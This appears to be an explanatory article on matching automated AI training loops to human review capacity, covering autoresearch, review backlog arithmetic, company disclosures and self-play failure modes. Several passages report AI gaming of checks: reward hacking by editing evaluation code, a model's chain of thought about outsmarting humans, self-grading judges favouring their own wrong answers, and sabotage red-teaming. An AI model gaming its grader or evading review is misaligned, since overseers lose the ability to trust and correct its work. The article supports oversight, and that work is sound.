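# Matching the Pace of Automated Training Loops to Human Review Capacity

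## What an automated training loop is and where people review it

An automated training loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system produces data or changes, a grader scores them, and the results update a model with little or no human action. The grader, which assigns the score that the loop optimises, can be a program, a set of tests, the model itself, or a reward model (a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer). Developers build such loops largely because of cost. Expert-written examples are expensive and slow to collect, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, while a model can generate and process data around the clock. People still choose the goal and check the results, but they can check only as fast as they can read.

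Automated training loops are older than today's language models. AlphaZero, a 2017 game-playing program, learned by playing against itself without outside supervision. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a progression from AlphaZero to language models that pose their own questions and learn from internal checks. AlphaZero had a perfect grader because the rules of a board game determine who won. Most of what people want from a language model has no such rules, so people have to build a grader and should check it.

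### One turn of the loop

In a loop that teaches a language model to program, the model might first generate sixteen solutions to one problem. A grader runs each solution against a set of tests and records a pass or a fail. The selection step keeps only the passing solutions. A training algorithm then updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that solutions like the passing ones become more likely. Finally, the loop saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, and starts the next turn from it.

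Because each turn starts from the last one's result, mistakes carry forward. If the tests pass a bad solution on turn three, the model on turn four is a little more likely to write another like it, and that one may pass too. This dependence on earlier results is part of how Yang and colleagues define self-improvement, in which earlier outputs supply the training signal for later updates without continuing human annotation or correction. Their definition allows outside parts such as reward models and test programs, as long as the loop runs by itself once started.

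### Four kinds of loop

Self-play loops generate the problems as well as the answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model in two roles. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output as the correct answer, or discards the program if it fails. As solver, the model sees the program and the input and predicts the output, which Python checks against the recorded answer. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct prediction. The proposer gets nothing for a problem that the solver always gets right or always gets wrong. Otherwise, it gets one minus the solver's average success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right one time in four earns it 0.75. Both rewards update the same weights. The training used no outside data, but people wrote the reward rules and chose Python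 to check the problems and answers.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used the same two roles in *Self-Questioning Language Models* but had no correct answers to compare against. Their solver gets a reward when its answer matches the majority answer among its own attempts. They call this a proxy for correctness, which is fair because sixteen attempts can agree and all be wrong.

In a synthetic data pipeline, a model writes or sorts training text, a filter scores it, and the text that passes goes into a training run that may come much later. Yang and colleagues describe how this worked for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. A Llama model rated pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings then filtered more than a trillion tokens (word fragments). The model only labeled the pages, which people had written. In other pipelines, models do more of the work.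 In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent explores a set of software tools, writes tasks that use them, and writes a function for each task that checks whether another agent has completed it.

In reinforcement learning with automatic grading, people supply more of the material, including the questions and the correct answers. The model writes its own reasoning, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. Training then increases the expected reward. There is usually no separate selection step, since the score determines how strongly each attempt counts in the update. Zhao and colleagues regard the dependence on expert-made questions as a limit on scale, but it helps reviewers because they can inspect the question set before the run.

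In the fourth kind of loop, a research agent edits training code. An experiment grades each change by training a model with the changed code and measuring how well the model does. The loop carries the code from turn to turn, so a fault can remain in the training recipe long after someone has deleted the first model it produced.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a small loop of this fourth kind (Karpathy, 2026). It gives a coding agent a working script for training a small language model and lets the agent experiment overnight on a single graphics processor. The loop has three main files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and evaluation code and stays fixed. `train.py` contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which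 the human writes in plain English.

One turn, as the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) sets it out, goes like this:

1. The agent edits `train.py` to try one idea and commits the edit to version control.
2. It runs the script, which trains a model for five minutes.
3. It reads the score, "validation bits per byte". This is the average number of bits that the trained model needs to encode each byte of text kept out of training, and lower is better.
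4. It logs the score, the memory used and a short description of the idea.
5. It keeps the edit if the score improved, reverts it if not, and starts again.

That comes to about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred in a night. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's two-day run made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster. Kahn notes that the agent was tuning a much smaller model, not itself.

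For planning review, the 20 accepted changes matter more than the 700 attempted. An accepted change is a change to the model, data, code or training recipe that the loop keeps and builds on. This run produced about ten a day, all edits to one script of some 630 lines, which is few enough for one person to read. Karpathy confined the agent to a single file partly to keep "diffs reviewable". But he also expects the large AI companies to run swarms of agents on codebases orders of magnitude bigger, with humans contributing "(optionally)" at the edges, and reviewing those changes would be a much larger job.

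The fixed file protects the score. An agent that could edit the evaluation code, the data split or the time limit could raise its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Autoresearch protects the file with a written rule in `program.md` rather than a lock, so the protection lasts only as long as the agent follows the rule.

### What a person can review

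There are several places to look, and an hour of attention buys something different at each.

- Individual outputs, such as a solution, a generated problem or a document. Reading them turns up things that no score records. Zhao and colleagues noticed that one version of their model occasionally wrote what they call concerning chains of thought, while their grader checked answers and format. The limit is quantity. At 250 words a minute, a trillion tokens would take one reader more than five thousand years.
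- The grader. It touches every output, so one mistake in it spreads everywhere, and so does one repair. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on AI-assisted chip design, treats any edit to a test as a change to the specification that needs its own review, even when the old test really was faulty.
- The data recipe, meaning the rules for what to generate, what to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest. It is short enough to read in full. Predicting what it will do to a model is much harder.
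- A code change, as in autoresearch.
- The decision to promote a checkpoint, either to be the starting point of the next round or to go into use. This comes up rarely, which makes it easy to staff. By then, though, the reviewer is looking at the combined effect of everything upstream and may have little idea which part caused what.

Teams can partly choose how large a unit of review is. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose reviewing "contributions", such as a completed experiment with its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. They define a contribution by its purpose and effect, so one may include hundreds of code commits or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs. Larger units mean fewer but longer reviews. Review capacity, the number of accepted changes that the available people can properly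 examine in a day, therefore depends on the size of unit a team chooses.

### Three arrangements of human involvement

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and asked who validates each system's improvements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, scoring is automatic, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements, and nobody reviews them. Autoresearch falls in the middle category because it chooses which changes to keep overnight based only on the score, and a person reads the log in the morning.

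Nearly all of the papers fall in that middle group too. Closed loops are rare, and the survey's clearest example is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the recipe, launched the runs, and used the evaluation results to select which changes to keep. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. People had still set its objective and the space it could search.

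The survey is better evidence about published research than about practice inside the large AI companies, which choose what to publish. The middle category, auditing outcomes, is also very wide. It includes both someone who reads every accepted change the next morning and someone who glances at a benchmark score at the end of the month. The label doesn't indicate review coverage, the share of accepted changes that a person has examined. Even a person who approves every change may not understand any of them, and Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless.

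### Amdahl's law

Suppose that one cycle of a team's work takes ten hours, nine of them on tasks that a loop can take over and one on human review. The loop then does the nine hours' work fifty times faster. The gain for the whole cycle is much less than fifty, and a formula named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967, gives the size of it. If a fraction *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

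$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 50, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.018 = 0.118, so the whole cycle becomes about 8.5 times faster. The nine hours shrink to just under eleven minutes, while the review still takes sixty, for a total of about 71 minutes. Review's share of the cycle rises from 10% to about 85%.

From here, faster agents hardly help. Doubling *s* to 100 raises the speedup to 9.2, and even infinitely fast agents would only bring it to 10. Halving the review time, with *s* still at 50, raises it to 14.7. Dropping review would raise it to more than 55, so the pressure to skip review grows as the agents improve.

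Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to the company itself and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as staff push more code. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same formula, with AI agents in place of processors and human thinking as the part that does not speed up. It also raises Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since a team can use its agents to get through more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing the same problems sooner. This increases output, but if every result needs checking, it also gives reviewers more to check.

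Amdahl's formula assumes that the loop waits for the reviewer, but many loops don't. In the example above, a loop that didn't wait would finish a change every eleven minutes while the reviewer spent an hour on each, so five or six would arrive for every one reviewed. In chip design, as Wang describes it, a change must pass verification before anyone accepts it, so easily generated candidates overwhelm the tools and the engineers, and the rate of accepted changes can fall. A loop with no such barrier keeps accepting changes, most of which nobody has read.

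### Too much to read, or too difficult to judge

Research on "scalable oversight" has covered two problems, the volume of work to review and its difficulty. A reviewer who could judge any one simple edit to a training script cannot keep up with ten thousand of them. The same reviewer may be unable to judge a single argument in unfamiliar mathematics, even given a month. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, which fits either problem. Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, which is about difficulty.

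Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The order may differ by field. Volume also makes output harder to understand, because a reviewer who skims a thousand easy changes loses the context needed to judge the next one. An Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's essay, describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

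The remedies still differ. When there is too much to read, more reviewers, a well-chosen sample or a slower loop will each help. Matching a loop's pace to its reviewers mainly addresses volume, and it doesn't help when a reviewer couldn't judge a result even with more time.

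## Measuring how far review has fallen behind

A team can measure how far review has fallen behind by counting how many changes its loop accepts each day, how many its people could properly examine, and how many they actually examined. The backlog is the number of accepted changes that nobody has examined yet. Utilisation is the work arriving for review divided by review capacity, and if it stays above 1, the backlog grows without limit.

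A hypothetical loop runs 400 experiments a day and accepts 40 changes. Four reviewers can each examine five changes a day, so review capacity is 20 changes a day and utilisation is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The 360 rejected experiments don't count towards utilisation. The backlog grows by 20 changes each working day and reaches 200 after ten. Coverage is 50%, since the reviewers have examined 200 of the 400 changes accepted over those ten days.

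If reviewers take changes in order of arrival, the delay before review also grows. On day ten they are reading the last of day five's changes, and the loop has had five days to build on any errors in them. A change accepted on day ten won't be reviewed until day twenty. Reviewers could read the newest changes first, but then half of each day's changes would never be reviewed.

This arithmetic assumes that the loop runs only on weekdays, which few loops do. If it also ran at weekends, it would accept 280 changes a week while the reviewers examined 100. Utilisation would be 2.8, and the backlog after two weeks would be 360 changes.

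Coverage is the easiest of these numbers to inflate. The four reviewers could spend half as long on each change, get through ten a day each, and report 100% coverage without anything in the log looking wrong. Whether the coverage figure is meaningful depends on whether five a day was a realistic estimate of how many changes one person can properly examine.

### Why capacity needs slack

If the team slows the loop until it accepts 19 changes a day, utilisation falls to 0.95 and the reviewers can keep up on average. Changes still wait, because arrivals and review times vary. A queue forms on a day when 25 changes come in, or when one review takes a whole afternoon. On a quiet day the reviewers run out of work, and they can't save the idle hours for later.

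Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for the average time that a change spends in review, including both the wait and the examination:

$$\text{mean time in review} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}$$

Capacity and arrivals are both counted per day, so the formula gives the time in review in days. At 16 arrivals it is 1/(20 − 16), or a quarter of a day. At 19 arrivals it is one day, and at 19.5 it is two. Going from 16 to 19 arrivals increases the work by less than a fifth but quadruples the time in review. The average number of changes in review is the arrival rate multiplied by the time in review, so it rises from 4 to 19. At 20 arrivals the formula divides by zero, and above 20 it gives no meaningful answer because the queue keeps growing.

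The formula assumes that changes arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that the four reviewers act as one person working four times as fast. Treating them as four separate people gives about 0.35 days at 16 arrivals and 1.09 days at 19, because one person needs a fifth of a day to review a change even when no others are waiting. Overnight loops also violate the assumption of random arrivals. If 16 changes are waiting when the reviewers start in the morning, the average change finishes review half a day later, even if every review takes exactly the same time.

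Rework also uses up spare review capacity. If one review in five sends a change back, and corrected versions are reviewed and sent back at the same rate, 16 new changes a day require 20 reviews. For a team that can complete 20 reviews a day, utilisation is then 1, even though the loop produces no more new changes than before.

A team that sets arrivals equal to capacity should therefore expect the queue to grow without limit. At a utilisation of 0.8, the four reviewers could handle 16 changes a day. To handle all 40 at the same utilisation, the team would need ten reviewers, with a capacity of 50 changes a day. The figure of 0.8 is arbitrary, and the right amount of slack depends on how long the team can tolerate a loop building on changes that nobody has read.

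### What the companies publish

The large AI companies publish much more about how much work their models do than about how much of that work people read. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share at the same speed.

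Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output as they would have produced without AI, and the company thinks even that was somewhat high. Such polls warrant caution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it was little help in judging the overall level of risk. Among its reasons were the sample size, the survey's framing, and METR's own past research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

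By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work. The measure comes from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. Bodkin and colleagues explain that Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. They note that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. The figure is a share of the work, so nobody can calculate utilisation from it, but it does show that the human role in about a quarter of the company's research and development has already shrunk to roughly that of a reviewer.

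OpenAI's *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) reports similar measures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, these include productivity per contributor, experiment speed, coding agent use by researcher and task, and the agents' success rates. It also breaks down how often people had to intervene by how long the task was expected to take. Neither company has proposed a level at which any of its metrics would trigger a limit.

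The intervention rate is the closest either company comes to measuring human attention, but it is ambiguous because a falling rate can mean that the agent makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, and takes this as evidence that the code works. Claude's success rates seem to support that, reaching 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another Claude model judges those sessions, and it counts one as a success only if the user didn't need to make corrections. The success rate could therefore also rise because users have stopped checking and so make very few corrections.

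Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One person's account doesn't establish how much work is reviewed at OpenAI, but it does show why an intervention rate needs to be reported with a figure for how much people looked at.

### Twice the pace of progress

The most thorough outside study of one company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took METR's staff eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but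 said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny also reports estimates from alternative analyses, which range from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

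Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and did. Anthropic's position in August, as Benzinga (2026) reported it, was that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

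Progress on benchmarks is a different thing from work arriving for review. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a way to get from one to the other. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are coming faster, they have to come two to three times as fast for the total to double.
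2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when compute stays the same. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten times.

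Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and its second step relies on a deliberately simple model. But Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about twelve times with the internal models. People don't read ten times faster than they did in 2024, so if the estimate is anywhere near right, either AI is doing a large part of the reading or that part isn't being done.

### Review in public code

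Open-source projects leave a public record of who reviewed what. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI on GitHub. They compared pull requests from the first three months of 2024, when coding agents left no detectable trace in these projects, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that other people can review before the project merges it.

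A merged pull request counted as reviewed if at least one person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For reviewed pull requests, the study also counted the comments people left on particular lines of code. It sorted the pull requests into three groups: those from "fleet operators", the 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter; those from other accounts that carry traces of AI use, such as a coding agent's signature in the commit record; and those from other accounts without such traces.

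| | January 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share reviewed by a person** | | | |
| No trace of AI | 77% | 82% | 79% |
| Traces of AI | – | 71% | 71% |
| Fleet operators | 44% | 43% | 20% |
| **Comments per thousand lines** | | | |
| No trace of AI | 4.13 | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| Traces of AI | – | 2.19 | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 1.92 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Much of the fall in review of fleet operators, which looks like the most dramatic result, comes from repositories that entered the sample later. In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of the fleet operators' pull requests in June 2026, the same share as in January 2024. The gap between the other two groups disappears when the researchers weight each repository by its number of regular contributors, so a few busy projects with little review probably account for it.

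The evidence for the drop in comments is stronger. In the same 332 repositories, comments on pull requests with no trace of AI fell from 4.26 to 2.11 per thousand lines. Across the full sample, excluding the fleet operators, people wrote roughly twice as many comments in June 2026 as in January 2024, but on about five times as much code. Multiplying the sample's comment rates by its lines of code gives about 17,000 comments on 4.1 million lines in January 2024 and about 37,000 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026.

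This is roughly what we would expect from the hypothetical reviewers who go from five changes a day to ten, with coverage holding steady while each change gets less attention. But the data can't establish that this happened, because comments are a weak proxy for attention. A reviewer can read for an hour, find nothing wrong and write nothing. An automated reviewer may already have caught the small mistakes that people used to point out. Some discussion may also have moved into conversations with the agent that wrote the code, which GitHub doesn't record.

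Lines of code are no better as a denominator. The study's count includes generated files and copies of other projects' code, which few people read closely. If an agent uses 200 lines where a person would have used 100, the comment rate halves even if reviewers read just as carefully. Traces of AI use appear in about 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but some popular tools leave none, so the group with no trace surely contains AI-written code. This may partly explain why that group's comment rate has fallen towards the other's.

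Bodkin and colleagues don't treat a steady metric as evidence of understanding, or a falling one as proof that understanding has been lost. They would use the numbers mainly to decide where to conduct comprehension audits, which question people about their own work. Review activity does carry some information, and they cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release. But if a team sets its reviewers a target for comments, they will write more comments, and that may be the only change.

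### What it costs to approve every change

A small project can still have a person approve everything that matters. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (Zhang, 2026) describes a set of scripts, prompts and memory files that AI agents use to turn a written specification into tested code. One model writes the code, a second reviews it, and the system merges it only if every test passes, without requiring a person to read it. The agents can also propose changes to the factory itself, but these take effect only after a human accepts them.

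Zhang tested whether human effort per task would fall as the factory learned from its failures. Over 20 days in November 2026, with one operator and six related repositories, the agents completed 127 tasks and filed 96 proposals. The five working projects, from earliest to latest, had 0.40, 0.95, 0.80, 1.00 and 1.50 proposals per completed task.

The last figure comes from only six tasks, so the steepness of the rise means little. Zhang's count also treats all proposals alike, though some take longer to judge than others. Still, there is no sign of the hoped-for fall. In total, a setup that one person runs produces nearly five proposals a day, which is a full load for one of the four hypothetical reviewers.

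Zhang also counted ten defects in the gates, the automatic checks that decide what the system may merge. The factory's own test harness found none of them, and an independent second agent found eight. Someone has to review the checks too, so a team that counts only accepted changes will underestimate how much work arrives for review.

### When output doubles and reverts don't rise

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) provides the best evidence that output can increase without getting worse. The study followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise. If review had collapsed under the load, one might expect more changes to have been merged in haste and then reverted.

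This is evidence against the gloomier reading of the GitHub numbers. It comes from a company with hundreds of developers and tracks what happened to the code afterwards, which comment counts don't measure. If the number of pull requests doubles and the share reverted stays the same, people still have twice as many reverts to deal with, but that is manageable.

A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault, so the reverted share can stay the same while review gets worse. The reverted share is the share of changes that are faulty multiplied by the share of those faults that people find and undo. If 4% of changes are faulty and people revert half of them, the reverted share is 2%. If the fault rate then doubles to 8% and tired reviewers catch only a quarter, the reverted share is still 2%, but the number of faults left in place per 1,000 changes rises from 20 to 60. If output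 also doubles to 2,000 changes, 120 faults remain.

The result doesn't show that this happened at the firm, because the same figures would appear if AI-written code were just as good as the code it replaced. Zhang had a similar problem comparing rules that name an automatic check with rules written only in prose. All five recorded recurrences of an old failure involved rules with checks, but this may be because people attach checks to the failures that happen most often. For example, a check that prevents 90% of twenty expected recurrences leaves two, while a written warning that prevents half of two expected recurrences leaves one. Counting observed failures can't separate how common a fault is from how well people guard against it.

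Counting reverts misses some faults even after people have found them, because developers often repair a bad change with a new one instead of withdrawing it, especially once later work depends on it. Other faults surface long after the counting has stopped. Zhang cites a study of two industrial software factories in which at least 5.6% of the issues marked as fixed, and so counted as successes, later turned out to have incorrect fixes.

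How much this matters depends on whether faults become obvious without review. In ordinary software many do, because a program crashes or a customer complains. A training loop may give no such signal. If a change lets some of the test questions leak into the training data, the score goes up, so nobody reverts the change. The firm's record is therefore more reassuring about product code than about training data or a training recipe.

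### Which numbers to collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. It treats oversight capacity separately from both, because a company may have enough skilled people and still decide to limit the time they spend on oversight. In the running example, if every accepted change needs a review, the work needs 40 reviews a day and gets 20. It would get fewer if a manager moved two of the reviewers onto new experiments.

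Under their definition, the need for oversight can also rise or fall while the number of changes stays the same. More reliable agents would reduce it, while faster progress could increase it because a single decision about the next model would have larger consequences. Utilisation doesn't reflect either effect, since it counts a trivial edit and a new training recipe as one change each.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in all. Several deal with AI capabilities or spending, but these bear directly on review:

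- Researcher time allocation. Time-tracking software records how many hours people spend on oversight and on everything else. It raises privacy concerns, but it would expose a team that holds coverage steady by halving the time per review.
- Oversight retrospectives. A team goes back over AI-generated work and compares the rate of defects at different levels of oversight.
- Oversight red-teaming. In a controlled setting, the team instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments or manipulate results, then counts how many attempts its safeguards catch.
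- Permission lists. The team writes down which actions its AI systems may take, and how much human approval each one needs. Actions that need none are changes that no reviewer will see in advance.
- AI use in high-stakes decisions. A survey asks how far AI shaped decisions such as which training runs to start, and how closely people oversaw its part.

Chan and colleagues consider the time records, permission lists and decision surveys the most feasible for a company to start with. Retrospectives take the most effort, because the team has to tag each piece of work with how much oversight it received, but they are the only metric on the list that tracks the gap directly. In the running example, the team would compare defects among the 200 changes its reviewers examined with defects among the 200 they didn't. The comparison is fair only if the team chose at random which changes to review. If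 reviewers sensibly pick the riskiest changes first, the reviewed half may have more defects, and a careless reader would wrongly conclude that review does harm.

Bodkin and colleagues object that these are lagging indicators and that nobody has said what value would be too high. That is true of most of them, but utilisation has a natural limit, because no team can stay above 1 and still read everything. The utilisation figure is only as accurate as the capacity estimate used to calculate it, which planted faults can test. If the four reviewers catch nine planted faults in ten when they each examine five changes a day, but only four in ten when they each examine ten, then the team's capacity is much nearer 20 changes a day than 40, whatever its coverage figures show.

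## What goes wrong when loops make their own data and grade their own work

Planted faults test reviewers fairly only if they resemble the faults that loops actually produce. Researchers have documented many of these, and where they occur depends on the kind of loop. When a loop writes its own problems or grades its own answers, the weak point is usually the answer key or the judge. Agents that can edit code have also interfered with the measurement of their results.

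### Self-play without a rulebook

AlphaZero could play millions of games without a person checking any of them, because it couldn't change the rules that decided who won. If it overrated a weak move, its opponent, a copy of itself, could exploit the move and win, so the result exposed the mistake.

Self-play leaves gaps even when the rules determine the winner exactly, because the program only reaches positions that its own style of play leads to. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, exploiting a weakness that KataGo's games against itself had not corrected.

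When a language model writes its own problems, nothing guarantees that a problem makes sense, has only one answer, or is recorded with the right answer. In *Absolute Zero*, where a model writes small programs and predicts their output, Python restores most of these guarantees by computing the answers. Zhao and colleagues also had the loop discard programs that used certain risky packages or gave different outputs on two runs. They used only two runs to save computing. A program that gives an odd result one time in a hundred would pass that check about 98% of the time, but such programs are probably too rare to do much harm.

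Some chains of thought worried Zhao and colleagues for reasons unrelated to wrong answers. One, from the version built on Llama-3.1-8B, included the aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which they call the "uh-oh moment". The same model's average benchmark score rose by 3.2 points. A few strange sentences from a small model are weak evidence of a lasting goal, but they conclude that a loop without human data still needs oversight.

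Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the Python interpreter and used majority votes instead. They started two copies of one base model. The challenger writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, which training then treats as correct. If a fraction *p* of the ten attempts agrees with the label, the challenger's reward is

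$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for near-duplicate questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree. Each round, the challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its ten attempts agreed.

This is a reasonable way to find questions of moderate difficulty, but it also favours questions on which a majority vote is unreliable. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o, a stronger outside model, as the answer key. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in round one, 69% in round two and 63% in round three. Chance could move each figure by six or seven points, which is too little to explain the fall. The questions also got harder. The solver saved after round one got 59% of the first round's questions right, but only 47% of the third's.

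A further test on a model with 4 billion parameters ran for four rounds and used Gemini to check the labels. In one variant, a single model played both roles.

| Round | Maths score, two models | Correct labels, two models | Maths score, one model | Correct labels, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
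| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

With two models, the maths score rose until round three while label accuracy fell by 22 points. A team watching only the maths score would have seen nothing wrong until round four. Gemini rated 49% of the third round's labels correct and GPT-4o rated 63% correct, so the measured accuracy depends a good deal on the checker and the sample, but both checks show the same decline.

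Bad labels don't fully explain the drop in performance. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse when 71% of its labels were still right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was improving with 49% right. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a single threshold of label accuracy to decide whether training is safe. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

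Label accuracy also fell in VisPlay, which applies a similar method to images. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VisPlay's estimated label accuracy fell from 72% at first to 61% by the third round.

But some loops avoid this. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a loop that starts with a small share of easy problems whose answers are known. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports an image loop with no outside data that was still improving on benchmarks in round five. That is encouraging, but *R-Zero* also improved on benchmarks while its labels got worse, so benchmark scores alone don't show that a loop's labels are still accurate.

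### Models that grade themselves

Majority voting only works when answers can match exactly. Essays and advice need a judge instead, and the most convenient judge is the model that wrote them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model based on Llama 2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five. It was then trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest, and the improved model scored the next round.

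Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a common benchmark rose from about 10% to 20%, and its grading of answers agreed slightly more often with human rankings. But its average answer also grew from about 1,100 characters to about 2,550. Automatic judges tend to favour long answers, and the benchmark used one, so some of the gain may have come from length. A reviewer could not have spotted this trend from one long answer, which might simply have been thorough.

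In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to maths problems. At first, it improved almost as much as a model trained on the correct answers. With longer training, it learned to give the same answer to every problem. Its answers then always agreed, so its reward stayed high while its accuracy collapsed. The researchers could detect this because they kept checking the model's answers against the correct ones.

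A milder problem is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, factual and coding questions with known answers to separate legitimate preference from bias. Much of the preference was legitimate, since a strong model's answers often are better. But when a model had answered wrongly, it often still preferred its own answer, and stronger models did so more. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. The judge in a self-grading loop is therefore least reliable when assessing its own mistakes, which are the ones it most needs to catch.

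Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, argue that a fixed judge eventually can no longer tell good answers from better ones, while a judge trained on its own scores risks reinforcing its biases. They instead train the judge on pairs of answers whose order doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. Some pairs rank an answer from the solver, which trains to answer well, above one from the challenger, which trains only to set hard tasks. Others rank an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt.

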